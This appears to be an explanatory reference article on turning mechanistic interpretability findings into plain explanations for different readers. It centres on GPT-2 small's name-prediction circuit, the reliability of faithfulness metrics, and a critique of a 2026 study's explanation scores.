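# Turning circuit-level findings about AI models into explanations for product managers, regulators and end users

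## What a circuit finding says, and who needs to use it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a neural network's internal parts to work out how the network produces its outputs. Researchers can read every number a model computes while it runs, change any of them, and observe the effect. The result is often a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that they claim produces a particular behaviour.

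Most people who make decisions about an AI system can't read a circuit. Product managers decide whether to release a feature, regulators decide whether a system may operate, and customers decide whether to accept its output. For a circuit finding to help any of them, someone has to explain it in ordinary words, which means leaving out most of the detail. It is hard to know whether the simplified explanation is still true of the model.

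The standard example since 2022 has been the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, which is a large part of why researchers have been able to analyze it in such detail.

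### Inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a study of the same task, reports that it has 124 million parameters in 12 layers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers, and every layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

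Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When a head brings information from "Mary" to the later word "to", researchers say that the head attends to "Mary", with a weight between 0 and 1. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every position separately. Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 and L9H9 both mean head 9 in layer 9.

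Researchers want to explain why the model prefers Mary to John, so they subtract John's score from Mary's and call the result the logit difference. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the task, reports an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of 3.56 on a single sentence means the model rates Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences, but it gave that name an average probability of only 49% because it spreads the rest over every other possible next word.

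Published answers to "how often does the model get this right?" differ, even for the same model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on its own set of prompts, while *From Correlation to Cause* found that the model preferred the right name every time in a smaller batch. A manager who hears "80%" and a colleague who hears "99%" may both have a correct figure.

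Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means neutralising it and measuring what the model does without it. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the output's usual level. Wang and colleagues instead replaced a head's output with its average over sentences of the same form about three unrelated people. Averaging removes information about which name to use, because that varies from sentence to sentence, but keeps the information that a name belongs there.

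Activation patching is more targeted. In the procedure that *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes, a researcher runs the model on one sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on a second sentence that differs in some chosen respect. The researcher replaces one activation in the second run with the saved one, sees how the output changes, and repeats this for every component of interest. What the experiment can find depends on how the two sentences differ, as the paper shows with variations on "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".

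| Names in the altered sentence | What patching can then locate |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Mary | the identity and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | its identity only, since its position stays the same |
| John and Mary … Alice | components that depend on a name occurring twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the components relevant to the task |

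The result also depends on the direction of copying. Copying activations from the original sentence into the altered one shows which are sufficient to bring "Mary" back, while copying the other way shows which are necessary to keep it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disrupting one changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only the second test would miss both.

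Some newer work uses features, which are finer units than attention heads. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that tends to be active for one recognisable kind of content, such as a city or a legal term. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on a single prompt.

### The circuit behind "Mary"

A model can solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small implements this procedure with 26 attention heads in seven classes. They found the heads by working backwards from the output, asking at each stage which earlier heads influenced the ones they had already identified.

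Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) are closest to the output. At the final word, they attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to into the output. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

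A name mover would copy "John" just as readily, but four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8 prevent this. They attend to the second "John" and pass on information that lowers the name movers' attention to John. When the researchers patched out that connection, the name movers' attention shifted towards the first "John". Most of the effect comes from a signal about the first "John"'s position in the sentence, and less comes from a signal carrying the name itself.

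The S-inhibition heads in turn rely on duplicate-token heads, which detect that "John" has occurred before, and on induction heads, which detect the same repetition less directly, using output from previous-token heads. Of the remaining heads, two negative name movers make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes, though this is speculation. Eight backup name movers do the name movers' job only when someone ablates the name movers.

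Circuit faithfulness is how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. But they left all the MLPs running, and the model cannot do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer, so saying that the circuit's 26 heads do the task is shorthand.

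The researchers also checked completeness, which means that the circuit and the model should respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. The responses were similar for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets where the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the effect the circuit is supposed to explain. The paper reports this openly, but summaries rarely include such qualifications.

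### What the readers have to decide

Suppose a payments app used a model of this kind to fill in the recipient's name from a chat message. The product manager has to decide whether to ship the feature, fix it or restrict it, perhaps to messages that mention only two people, so she needs to know which messages it gets wrong and how often. A regulator deciding whether to approve the system, question the company or impose a sanction needs to know whether the company's explanation holds for everyone who uses the app. The person sending the money either relies on the name the app fills in or contests it after the money goes to the wrong person. He cares about one payment, and in some settings the law entitles him to an explanation of it.

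None of these people can do much with "head 9.9 has a large direct effect on the logit difference". In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) define an interpretability method as any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of a language system. For them, an explanation also requires someone to select the relevant insights and communicate them in terms a particular audience can understand. They distinguish local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern the system's behaviour in general. End users mostly want local explanations, while business decision-makers mostly want global ones.

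The distinction comes from Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which reviews research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. Miller argues that showing someone a chain of causes is causal attribution, and that a lay reader can't be expected to turn it into an explanation without help. When people ask for an explanation, they want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect one or two selected causes, rarely the full set. A good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes.

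The logit difference fits part of this rather well, since it is defined as a contrast between Mary and John. But the reader may have another contrast in mind. Someone whose payment went to the wrong person may be asking why the app filled in a name at all instead of asking him. The IOI circuit doesn't explain this, because the averaging that isolates it holds constant the fact that a name comes next.

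These readers may not need circuits at all. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to classify about 2,000 interpretability papers and found that researchers outside language technology rarely use explanations of internal components. They also expect regulators to prefer tests that need only inputs and outputs. A regulator might be satisfied, for example, to see that a model performs equally well for two groups of people. Such tests seem sufficient for many decisions. If the payments model picks the wrong person in a quarter of messages of a certain kind, the manager can act on that figure without knowing about attention heads.

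A circuit can add a reason to test that kind of message. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that works by detecting repetition should struggle when *both* names occur twice. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which GPT-2 small wrongly preferred John rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of John had no such effect (0.4%). They concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort. Testing inputs and outputs can't settle questions about the model's reasons, such as whether it relied on something it should have ignored.

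### From the model to a decision

Researchers isolate a circuit in GPT-2 small and describe what its components do. Someone then condenses the descriptions into a summary for one audience, and a reader uses that summary to make a decision about the payments app. Any of these four steps can go wrong even when the others are done well.

The choices researchers make when isolating a circuit affect the result. A researcher who ablated the three name movers and looked only at the output would see the logit difference fall by only 5%, because the backup heads take over, and might conclude that the name movers hardly matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses recovery of the eight known backups as a test for methods meant to find such substitutes, so researchers are still working on this problem.

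The 87% is also less reliable than it looks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit's faithfulness with different but reasonable ablation methods. Some variants gave scores below 0% or above 100%. When they ablated individual connections at the specified positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%. Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a circuit to explain a single payment to a customer.

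Setting components to zero gives a circuit that includes the parts that decide a name should come next, while replacing them with their average values gives one that takes this as given and chooses between Mary and John. The researchers don't conclude that one method is correct. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which question the experiment was designed to answer.

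The size of a circuit varies just as much, depending on the faithfulness threshold researchers choose. For an ordinarily trained model, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that 512 connections were enough to reach 70% faithfulness on the IOI task, while reaching 95% took 16,000. A claim that a small circuit performs a task may therefore only reflect a lenient threshold.

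Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that software increasingly automates the search for circuits, but describing what the parts do remains laborious and hard to standardise. The label "backup name mover" shows how a description can hide differences between parts. The eight heads in that class share the label because of what they do after an ablation. Four of them closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names, one favours the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

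Labels can also be doubtful. Earlier work on the IOI task in another small model, Pythia-160M, described head 2.6 as a previous-token head, meaning one that attends to the token just before. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked this head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

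The summary "The model crosses out the repeated name and outputs the other one" is short and memorable, and it follows from the descriptions. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on sentences that mention Mary a second time, which they made by inserting "Mary was happy" between the part about going to the store and the part about giving the drink. Both names now occur twice, so crossing out repeated names leaves none to output, and if the summary were right, the model should fail. The full model still favoured Mary, at about 89% when its average logit difference of 2.118 is converted into a probability between the two names.

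The circuit did something stranger, as their three sets of 200 prompts show.

| Mentions of Mary / John | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 / 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 / 2 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit outperforms the model it comes from on the harder sentences. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. In the published circuit, only the second "John" has a route into the duplicate-detecting heads. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore blocks the signal that Mary has also occurred twice, so the circuit always steers away from John. The full model receives both signals, which weakens its preference. When Nainani and colleagues searched again for circuits on the sentences with two Marys, they recovered every head of the original, with 92% overlap in the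 connections. The original circuit's list of components was good, but the three-step summary of it was too simple. The summary correctly led Wang and colleagues to expect trouble with repeated names, but it was wrong about how much.

Readers draw their own conclusions from an explanation, and they can get them wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't establish how a model behaves outside the prompts the researchers used, but the sentence "the model crosses out the repeated name" doesn't mention that limit. A manager who reads it might conclude that she can ship a feature for chats where people constantly repeat each other's names. She might also take "87% faithful" to mean "right 87% of the time", when it means that 26 heads preserve 87% of a score difference. A regulator who is told, correctly, that three heads copy the name into the output might order the company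 to disable them, and then find the behaviour almost unchanged because backup heads take over.

### Accurate, convincing, understood, useful

People call an explanation "good" for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep these apart.

Circuit faithfulness compares outputs, so it can be high for the wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues built a version of their circuit without the backup and negative heads, and it scored about as well as the full one, but removing heads at random showed it was incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps in the explanation match the model's intermediate computations. Explanation faithfulness applies the second idea to an account in words,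 and means how closely the account matches what the model computes.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it must be kept separate from faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

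The Mary sentence is another example. Asked why a model would answer "Mary", many people would probably say that John can't give a drink to himself. That sounds right, and a person might justify the answer that way. But adding "Mary had a good day" shouldn't disrupt the answer of a model that worked out who was giving what to whom. It does disrupt GPT-2 small's answer, as one would expect if the model depends heavily on repetition.

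*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that researchers can measure an explanation's plausibility with user studies because readers can report on it. Readers can't report on faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a person who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers can't measure faithfulness directly either. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary by task and model.

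Comprehension is whether the reader understood what the explanation was meant to convey. Giving people the explanation and a new sentence, then asking what the model will do, tests both their comprehension and the explanation's accuracy. A reader who perfectly understood "cross out repeated names" would predict failure when both names occur twice, and would usually be wrong because the explanation doesn't fit that case.

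An explanation is useful if the reader makes better decisions with it than without it, and even a completely false explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions improve, even though every highlight is a false statement about what the model relied on. Such a system could be good enough for the payments manager, but not for a regulator who is asking what the model relied on.

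Researchers are more familiar with the reverse failure, in which an explanation is faithful but too detailed to use. A complete account of all 26 heads, with their attention weights, would be the most faithful of the explanations here, but no one outside the field could use it. Any shorter version is an approximation, and Jacovi and Goldberg accept that it will be wrong for some inputs. They propose grading faithfulness on a scale, separately for different tasks and kinds of input, and asking whether it is sufficient for the purpose. By that standard, "the model crosses out the repeated name" is a decent explanation for sentences where one name occurs twice but a poor one for sentences where both do. Whoever passes it on ought to say which kind of sentence the reader will see.

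## From attention heads to one sentence: a study on GPT-2

*Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) turns findings about GPT-2 small's attention heads into English explanations, using the Mary-and-John task. The preprint came out of a master's thesis at Hochschule Trier in Germany and covers only one task, one very small model and 50 sentences. But it reports enough numbers for readers to check whether its explanations are faithful.

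### Six heads and two ways of describing them

Mahale built the 50 prompts from 25 pairs of names and two templates. In the first template, two people go to the store and one gives the other a drink. In the second, they go to the park and one hands the other a flower. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on every prompt, by an average of 3.36.

For activation patching, Mahale made an altered version of each prompt by swapping the positions of the names. The average logit difference fell to −3.53, so the swap must have turned John into the right answer. Mahale then copied one head's output at a time from the original run into the altered run and calculated how much of the original score came back (LD stands for logit difference):

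effect of a head = (LD after patching − LD altered) ÷ (LD original − LD altered)

An effect of 0% means that a head changes nothing, and 100% means that it would restore the original preference by itself. The full distance is 3.36 + 3.53 = 6.89 points of logit difference, so an effect of 17.4% is about 1.2 points. These six heads had the largest effects.

| Role, according to Mahale | Heads and their effects | Sum for the role |
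|---|---|---|
| Name mover | L9H9 (17.4%) and L9H6 (6.3%) | 23.7% |
| S-inhibition | L8H10 (12.3%) and L7H3 (10.3%) | 22.6% |
| Backup name mover | L10H6 (8.9%) and L10H0 (6.2%) | 15.1% |
| All six heads | | 61.4% |

The label "backup" for L10H0 looks wrong. Wang and colleagues, whose classification Mahale used, count L10H0 among the three main name movers. A reader would assume from the label that the head does little in normal operation.

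The total is also less reliable than it appears, because Mahale measured the heads separately and then added the results. S-inhibition heads work by steering the name movers, so restoring an S-inhibition head can recover some of the same score as restoring the name mover it steers. The sum counts any overlap twice.

None of the six heads detects that John occurs twice, although the published circuit depends on detecting the repetition. The choice of altered prompt probably explains this. Both versions of each prompt contain a repeated name, so a head that only registers the repetition behaves much the same in both, and copying its output changes little. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), a study of how components interact during patching, reports this effect for a similar replacement of names. In that study, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26, although one ranked second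 when the altered sentences used three unrelated names.

Mahale turned the results into sentences in two ways. The first used a template with slots for the prediction and the heads. Its explanation for the Mary sentence was that the model predicts "Mary" "because L9H9 and L9H6 attend to it with high attention", and that these heads copy the indirect object. For the second, Mahale gave a language model the head names, attention weights and prediction confidence, and asked for one or two sentences. The resulting explanation was that L9H9 "attends to Mary with 66.5% attention while giving John only 7.0%", and that this identifies Mary as the recipient.

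The second version reads better, but it overstates what the experiment showed. It mentions only one of the six heads. The 66.5% measures where that head attends, though a customer would probably read it as the chance that Mary is correct. The head's measured effect on the answer was 17.4%, and Mahale warns in the literature review that attention weights often fail to match what matters to a model's output. At least on Wang and colleagues' account, L9H9 copies whichever name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads steer that attention, so L9H9 doesn't itself identify the recipient.

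### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and F1

Mahale scored faithfulness by adapting two measures from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations that highlight the words a model relied on. The adapted measures apply to explanations that cite attention heads instead of words.

sufficiency = sum of the cited heads' contributions ÷ LD original

comprehensiveness = 1 − (LD with the cited heads ablated ÷ LD original)

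F1 = 2 × sufficiency × comprehensiveness ÷ (sufficiency + comprehensiveness)

High sufficiency is supposed to mean that the cited heads are enough to account for the prediction, and high comprehensiveness is supposed to mean that the prediction depends on them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it stays close to the lower one. For the circuit, F1 is 2 × 100 × 22.0 ÷ 122.0 = 36.1. Mahale compared the circuit with six random heads and with heads ranked by how widely they spread their attention.

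| Heads cited | Sufficiency (%) | Comprehensiveness (%) | F1, recomputed (%) | F1, reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six circuit heads | 100.0 | 22.0 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Attention-based | 16.7 | 26.6 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Random | 46.7 | 28.8 | 35.6 | 35.6 |

The F1 scores are correct, apart from small rounding differences. Mahale correctly emphasises that the circuit beats the attention baseline by 75%, but never discusses that it beats random heads by only 0.4 points. Ablating six random heads also did more damage than ablating the six that Mahale had selected for their importance. The circuit ranks last of the three on comprehensiveness.

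The random result may be a fluke. Mahale doesn't report the number of random sets or the spread of the baselines, and a single draw of six from the model's 144 heads has a 23% chance of including at least one of the circuit's six. Still, a list of important components offered to a regulator should at least clearly outperform a random list, and this one doesn't.

The circuit's whole advantage comes from its sufficiency of 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. If six heads carry 61.4% of the effect, one would expect their sufficiency to be 61.4%. That would lower the circuit's F1 to 32.4, below the score reported for random heads, though calculating sufficiency differently would presumably change the random heads' score too.

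Part of the answer may be that the two percentages have different denominators. The effects are shares of 6.89, the distance between the original and altered runs, while sufficiency is a share of 3.36. In points of logit difference, 61.4% of 6.89 is 4.23, which is 126% of 3.36. If Mahale's code caps scores at 100%, that would produce a perfect score. A cap would also explain why sufficiency has a reported standard deviation of 0.0 over 50 prompts, while comprehensiveness has one of 17.3 points on the same prompts. The paper doesn't mention a cap.

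The random heads' score doesn't fit the formula either. According to Mahale, the 138 heads outside the circuit share the remaining 38.6% of the effect, so six heads drawn at random from all 144 should carry about 4% on average. Even with the smaller denominator, their score would be below 10%, far from the reported 46.7%. The attention baseline's 16.7% is one sixth, so perhaps the code counts how many of the six cited heads pass some test, but this is a guess. According to the paper, the code will be released after the thesis is submitted. No explanation should repeat the "100% sufficient" figure until someone can check it.

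Comprehensiveness is easier to interpret. The model can mostly do without the six heads to which the explanation attributes its answer. With all six ablated, the average logit difference is still 2.62, or 78% of the original 3.36. On a single sentence, that would mean the model rates Mary about 14 times as probable as John, compared with 29 times before.

### Backup heads and self-repair

An explanation can be correct and still get a low comprehensiveness score. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two identical circuits, each able to produce the answer alone. An explanation that cites the first circuit describes something the model does. But ablating that circuit changes nothing, because the second still works, so the explanation gets a comprehensiveness score of 0%.

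GPT-2 small behaves somewhat like this. Mahale's six heads include all three main name movers, which the backup heads can replace. At least seven of the eight known backups are still running when Mahale ablates the six. Researchers call this substitution self-repair, and some also call it the hydra effect, a name from 2023 work that found the same kind of compensation after removing a crucial attention head or a whole layer. Wang and colleagues suspect that it comes from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the model learns to work without them, but they didn't test this.

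Mahale also attributes the 22% to backups, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why random heads scored higher. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found something similar across six tasks and five models. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task. These circuits consisted of attention heads and MLPs. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their task but varied much more from one example to another.

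So performance can fall after ablation simply because the ablation damaged the model. The amount of damage depends on what replaces the missing output, and Mahale doesn't say what replaced it. A better test would be to ablate the cited heads together with their backups and compare the result with ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads.

Comprehensiveness also varied a lot between prompts. It was below 15% in 34% of them, between 15% and 25% in another 30%, and above 25% in the rest. Mahale sorts the low cases into three categories. In some, the behaviour comes from many heads with moderate effects, so no short list would be adequate. In others, the list is missing a head that matters for that prompt, because Mahale cited the same six heads every time, chosen by their average effect. In the third category, some heads are active but add nothing to the explanation's coverage. The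 paper doesn't report how many cases fall into each.

Head L10H10 appears in 82% of the low cases but isn't among the six. When Mahale added it, F1 fell from 36.0 to 34.4. Mahale took this as a sign of redundancy, which is doubtful. If sufficiency stayed at 100%, an F1 of 34.4 means that comprehensiveness fell to about 21%, so ablating seven heads did slightly less damage than ablating six. If L10H10 had been compensating for the others, ablating it too should have done more damage.

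For end users, the most relevant result is that GPT-2's confidence in its answer had no correlation with the explanation's comprehensiveness (r = 0.009). A confident answer is therefore no sign that the explanation covers what the model relied on. Mahale recommends that systems report comprehensiveness next to each explanation. With only 50 prompts, however, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.27 to 0.29, so there could still be a modest correlation. The prompts were also easy, and the model answered all of them correctly. The relationship might be different where the model makes mistakes.

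### Scores that ignore the wording

Mahale calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the same six heads however the explanation was worded, so a sentence claiming that L9H9 *avoids* Mary would have received the same scores of 100% and 22%.

Mahale scored the wording of the explanations separately, on 30 prompts. The language model's explanations scored 99% and the template's 60%, which the abstract reports as a 66% improvement. According to the appendix, an explanation gets one point for each of five things: naming specific heads, giving attention percentages, naming the prediction, naming the indirect object and naming the subject. (The main text has a different list, which includes brevity.) GPT-2 was right every time, so the prediction and the indirect object were always the same name, and an explanation that gives that name once, such as "Mary", gets two points.

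The template lost its two points because it gave no percentages and didn't mention John. But the template in the paper's methods section has a slot for a percentage, and filling it would have raised the score to 80%. Also adding "rather than John" would have raised it to 100%. The comparison mostly shows that Mahale told the language model to use information that the template left out.

Two of the five criteria make explanations worse for readers outside the field. A product manager has no use for "L9H9" and is likely to misread "66.5% attention". An explanation that said "John's name appears twice, so the model chose Mary" would lose both points, although it is the only version here that a customer could check against the message. The score also doesn't penalise false statements about the mechanism. The study had no human evaluation, which Mahale lists as a limitation, so it is unknown whether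 readers understood the explanations or made better decisions with them.

It is also unclear how much the language model relied on the data it received. The IOI circuit is famous enough that a model can describe it from memory, sometimes wrongly. In one example from Haklay and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude listed the published classes of heads but got the task backwards, stating that the repeated name is the one to predict. Mahale could have tested for this by supplying false data, such as swapped attention weights for Mary and John, and checking whether the explanations changed.

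Activation patching can also test an explanation after a model has written it. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, asked models to answer a question and then explain the answer. They replaced a few words so that the question had a different answer, and restored the model's original activations one position and one layer at a time. This showed which activations mattered for the answer. They repeated the procedure for the explanation and compared the two patterns:

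causal faithfulness = 1 − cosine distance between the two patterns

The causal faithfulness score is high when the answer and the explanation depend on the same positions and layers, even if the effects differ in overall size. Yeo and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On commonsense questions, the versions trained to follow instructions scored 25, 39 and 37 out of 100, while the versions without that training scored 13, 18 and 34. An older measure, which estimates the importance of input words without using the model's internals, ranked the six models very differently. It put the largest instruction-trained model last, with a score of 15, while causal faithfulness put it second.

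Unlike Mahale's scores, this test depends on the explanation the model wrote. But an answer and its explanation can draw on the same activations and still disagree. A model might choose Mary because John's name is repeated and then explain that John can't give a drink to himself. Both rely heavily on the two occurrences of "John", so the score could be high even though the stated reason is false. The method also needs the model to explain itself, whereas in Mahale's pipeline a second model writes about GPT-2. Mahale plans to add measures of this kind.

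### Whether the circuit is right

Even a perfect translation would repeat any mistakes in the circuit. Researchers have scrutinized the IOI circuit more than almost any other, with mixed results.

The circuit holds up fairly well when the sentences change, since GPT-2 reuses the same heads when Mary's name occurs more than once. But the heads can behave differently. Nainani and colleagues found that S-inhibition head 8.6 in the full model normally attends to the second "John", but with two Marys it splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". A description of what a head does on one kind of prompt may therefore be false on another, even when GPT-2 uses the same heads.

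*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt and found that GPT-2's circuits fall into groups by whether the giver or the recipient is named first. Both of Mahale's templates name the recipient first, so the six heads and their percentages describe only prompts in that order.

A stricter test of the circuit gave a much lower figure than the published 87%. *Causal Scrubbing* introduced an algorithm that ablates activations throughout a network except along the paths that a hypothesis identifies as important. Applying it to the IOI circuit on 100 sentences, with activations on the other paths replaced by those from sentences about other people, left an average logit difference of 1.854, about half of the original. Also restricting the paths through the MLPs left 22%. The standard deviation was 2.127 in both cases, larger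 than the average, so the ablated model probably scored the wrong name higher on a fair number of sentences.

These results are compatible with the 87% because the tests differ. Replacing activations with those from another sentence is more disruptive than replacing them with an average. Causal scrubbing also selects individual paths, whereas the 87% comes from keeping or removing whole heads. The circuit may still be one of the best short descriptions of how GPT-2 does the task, but many other paths contribute, and nobody has a short description of those.

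The result also depends on which sentences researchers use to find the circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created variants of the IOI task, for example with three people instead of two, or with single letters instead of names. They used 600 prompts to search for a circuit on each variant, then tested it on a related variant. In six of the seven pairs of variants they tested in GPT-2 small, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant. In the seventh pair, neither did. One-way success suggests that the mechanisms overlap, and one may contain the other. Still, if a payments team's test messages all mention two people, the circuit it finds may not explain how the model handles messages that mention three.

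A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even when it combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and ran an ordinary circuit search on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model than GPT-2. The search returned one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the circuit from the mixed tasks was a combination of two mechanisms. A one-sentence explanation of it would have described a process that the model never carries out.

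Very different circuits can produce the same answers, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write "the model does this because". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a set of connections in GPT-2 that could do the IOI task with every other connection set to zero. Then they searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. With either set, the model chose the right name 100% of the time. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, or 4.1% of all the connections in either, which is about what one would expect by chance. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

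Chen and colleagues argue that this goes beyond backup heads, which take over only after an ablation, because the alternative circuits are all active while the model runs normally. The evidence that they are all active is weaker. When they removed the first set from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though more than 90% of the second set's connections were still in place. The second set can do the task when the rest of the model is switched off, but it evidently couldn't make up for the loss of the first set here, and it is still unclear whether the intact model uses both.

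The number of circuits that fit also depends on how strictly researchers define the behaviour. A stricter definition leaves fewer rival explanations, but still more than one. The circuits above only had to rate Mary above John. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% under a comparable requirement, but by 34.0% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

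The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has just three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. It chooses the right name in 86.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues classify head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. The circuit plausibly works anyway because the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the score of every name in the sentence, John's twice and Mary's once.

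If that is correct, this circuit would justify a different sentence, "the model marks a name down each time it appears". On ordinary prompts, the new sentence predicts the same answers as "the model crosses out the repeated name". But when Mary occurs three times and John twice, it predicts John, while the full model still favors Mary on average. Someone choosing between two explanations can run the model on inputs for which they predict different answers.

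### The finding written for three readers

The three versions below are illustrations written for this reference, and no study has tested them on readers. They assume that the payments app runs on GPT-2 small and has to choose between two people named in a message.

For the product manager:

> In 50 short test messages about two people, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. It relies heavily on which name is repeated. In a separate test where both names were repeated, it ranked the wrong name higher in about 23% of cases. We recommend measuring how often your users write messages like that before you release the feature.

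This explanation omits the heads, their percentages and all three faithfulness scores, none of which would change her decision. It also omits some details that could matter. The 50 messages always named the recipient first and never mentioned a third person. "Preferred" means only that the model rated one name above the other, not that it would have written that name. The explanation also may not hold if the model is upgraded. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly influenced the answer didn't attend to either name.

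A regulator needs to know how strong the evidence is:

> The developer used 50 sentences of two types to identify six components that affect which name the model chooses. Switching off all six reduced the model's preference for the right name by 22% on average, while switching off six random components reduced it by 29%. The test therefore doesn't show that the model depends on these six in particular, and it can't establish why the model made any individual decision.

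This version omits the heads' roles. It also omits the 61.4% figure, because it depends on adding overlapping effects, and the 100% figure, because nobody can currently reproduce it. Backup heads are left out too, which might lead the regulator to think that the six components are irrelevant. If the regulator is considering an order to disable a component, the explanation has to include the backup heads.

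The customer needs something much shorter:

> The app suggested Mary because John's name appears twice in your message and hers appears once. This method can make mistakes, so check the name before you send money.

This version leaves out almost all the detail, including how often the mistakes happen, but it makes the strongest claim of the three. It gives the cause of one particular suggestion, while the evidence comes from averages over many sentences. The company could check the claim without looking inside the model by replacing the second "John" in that message with a third name and running the model again. If the preference for Mary stays just as strong, the explanation is wrong for that customer, regardless of the average results.

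## Labelling and summarising attribution graphs

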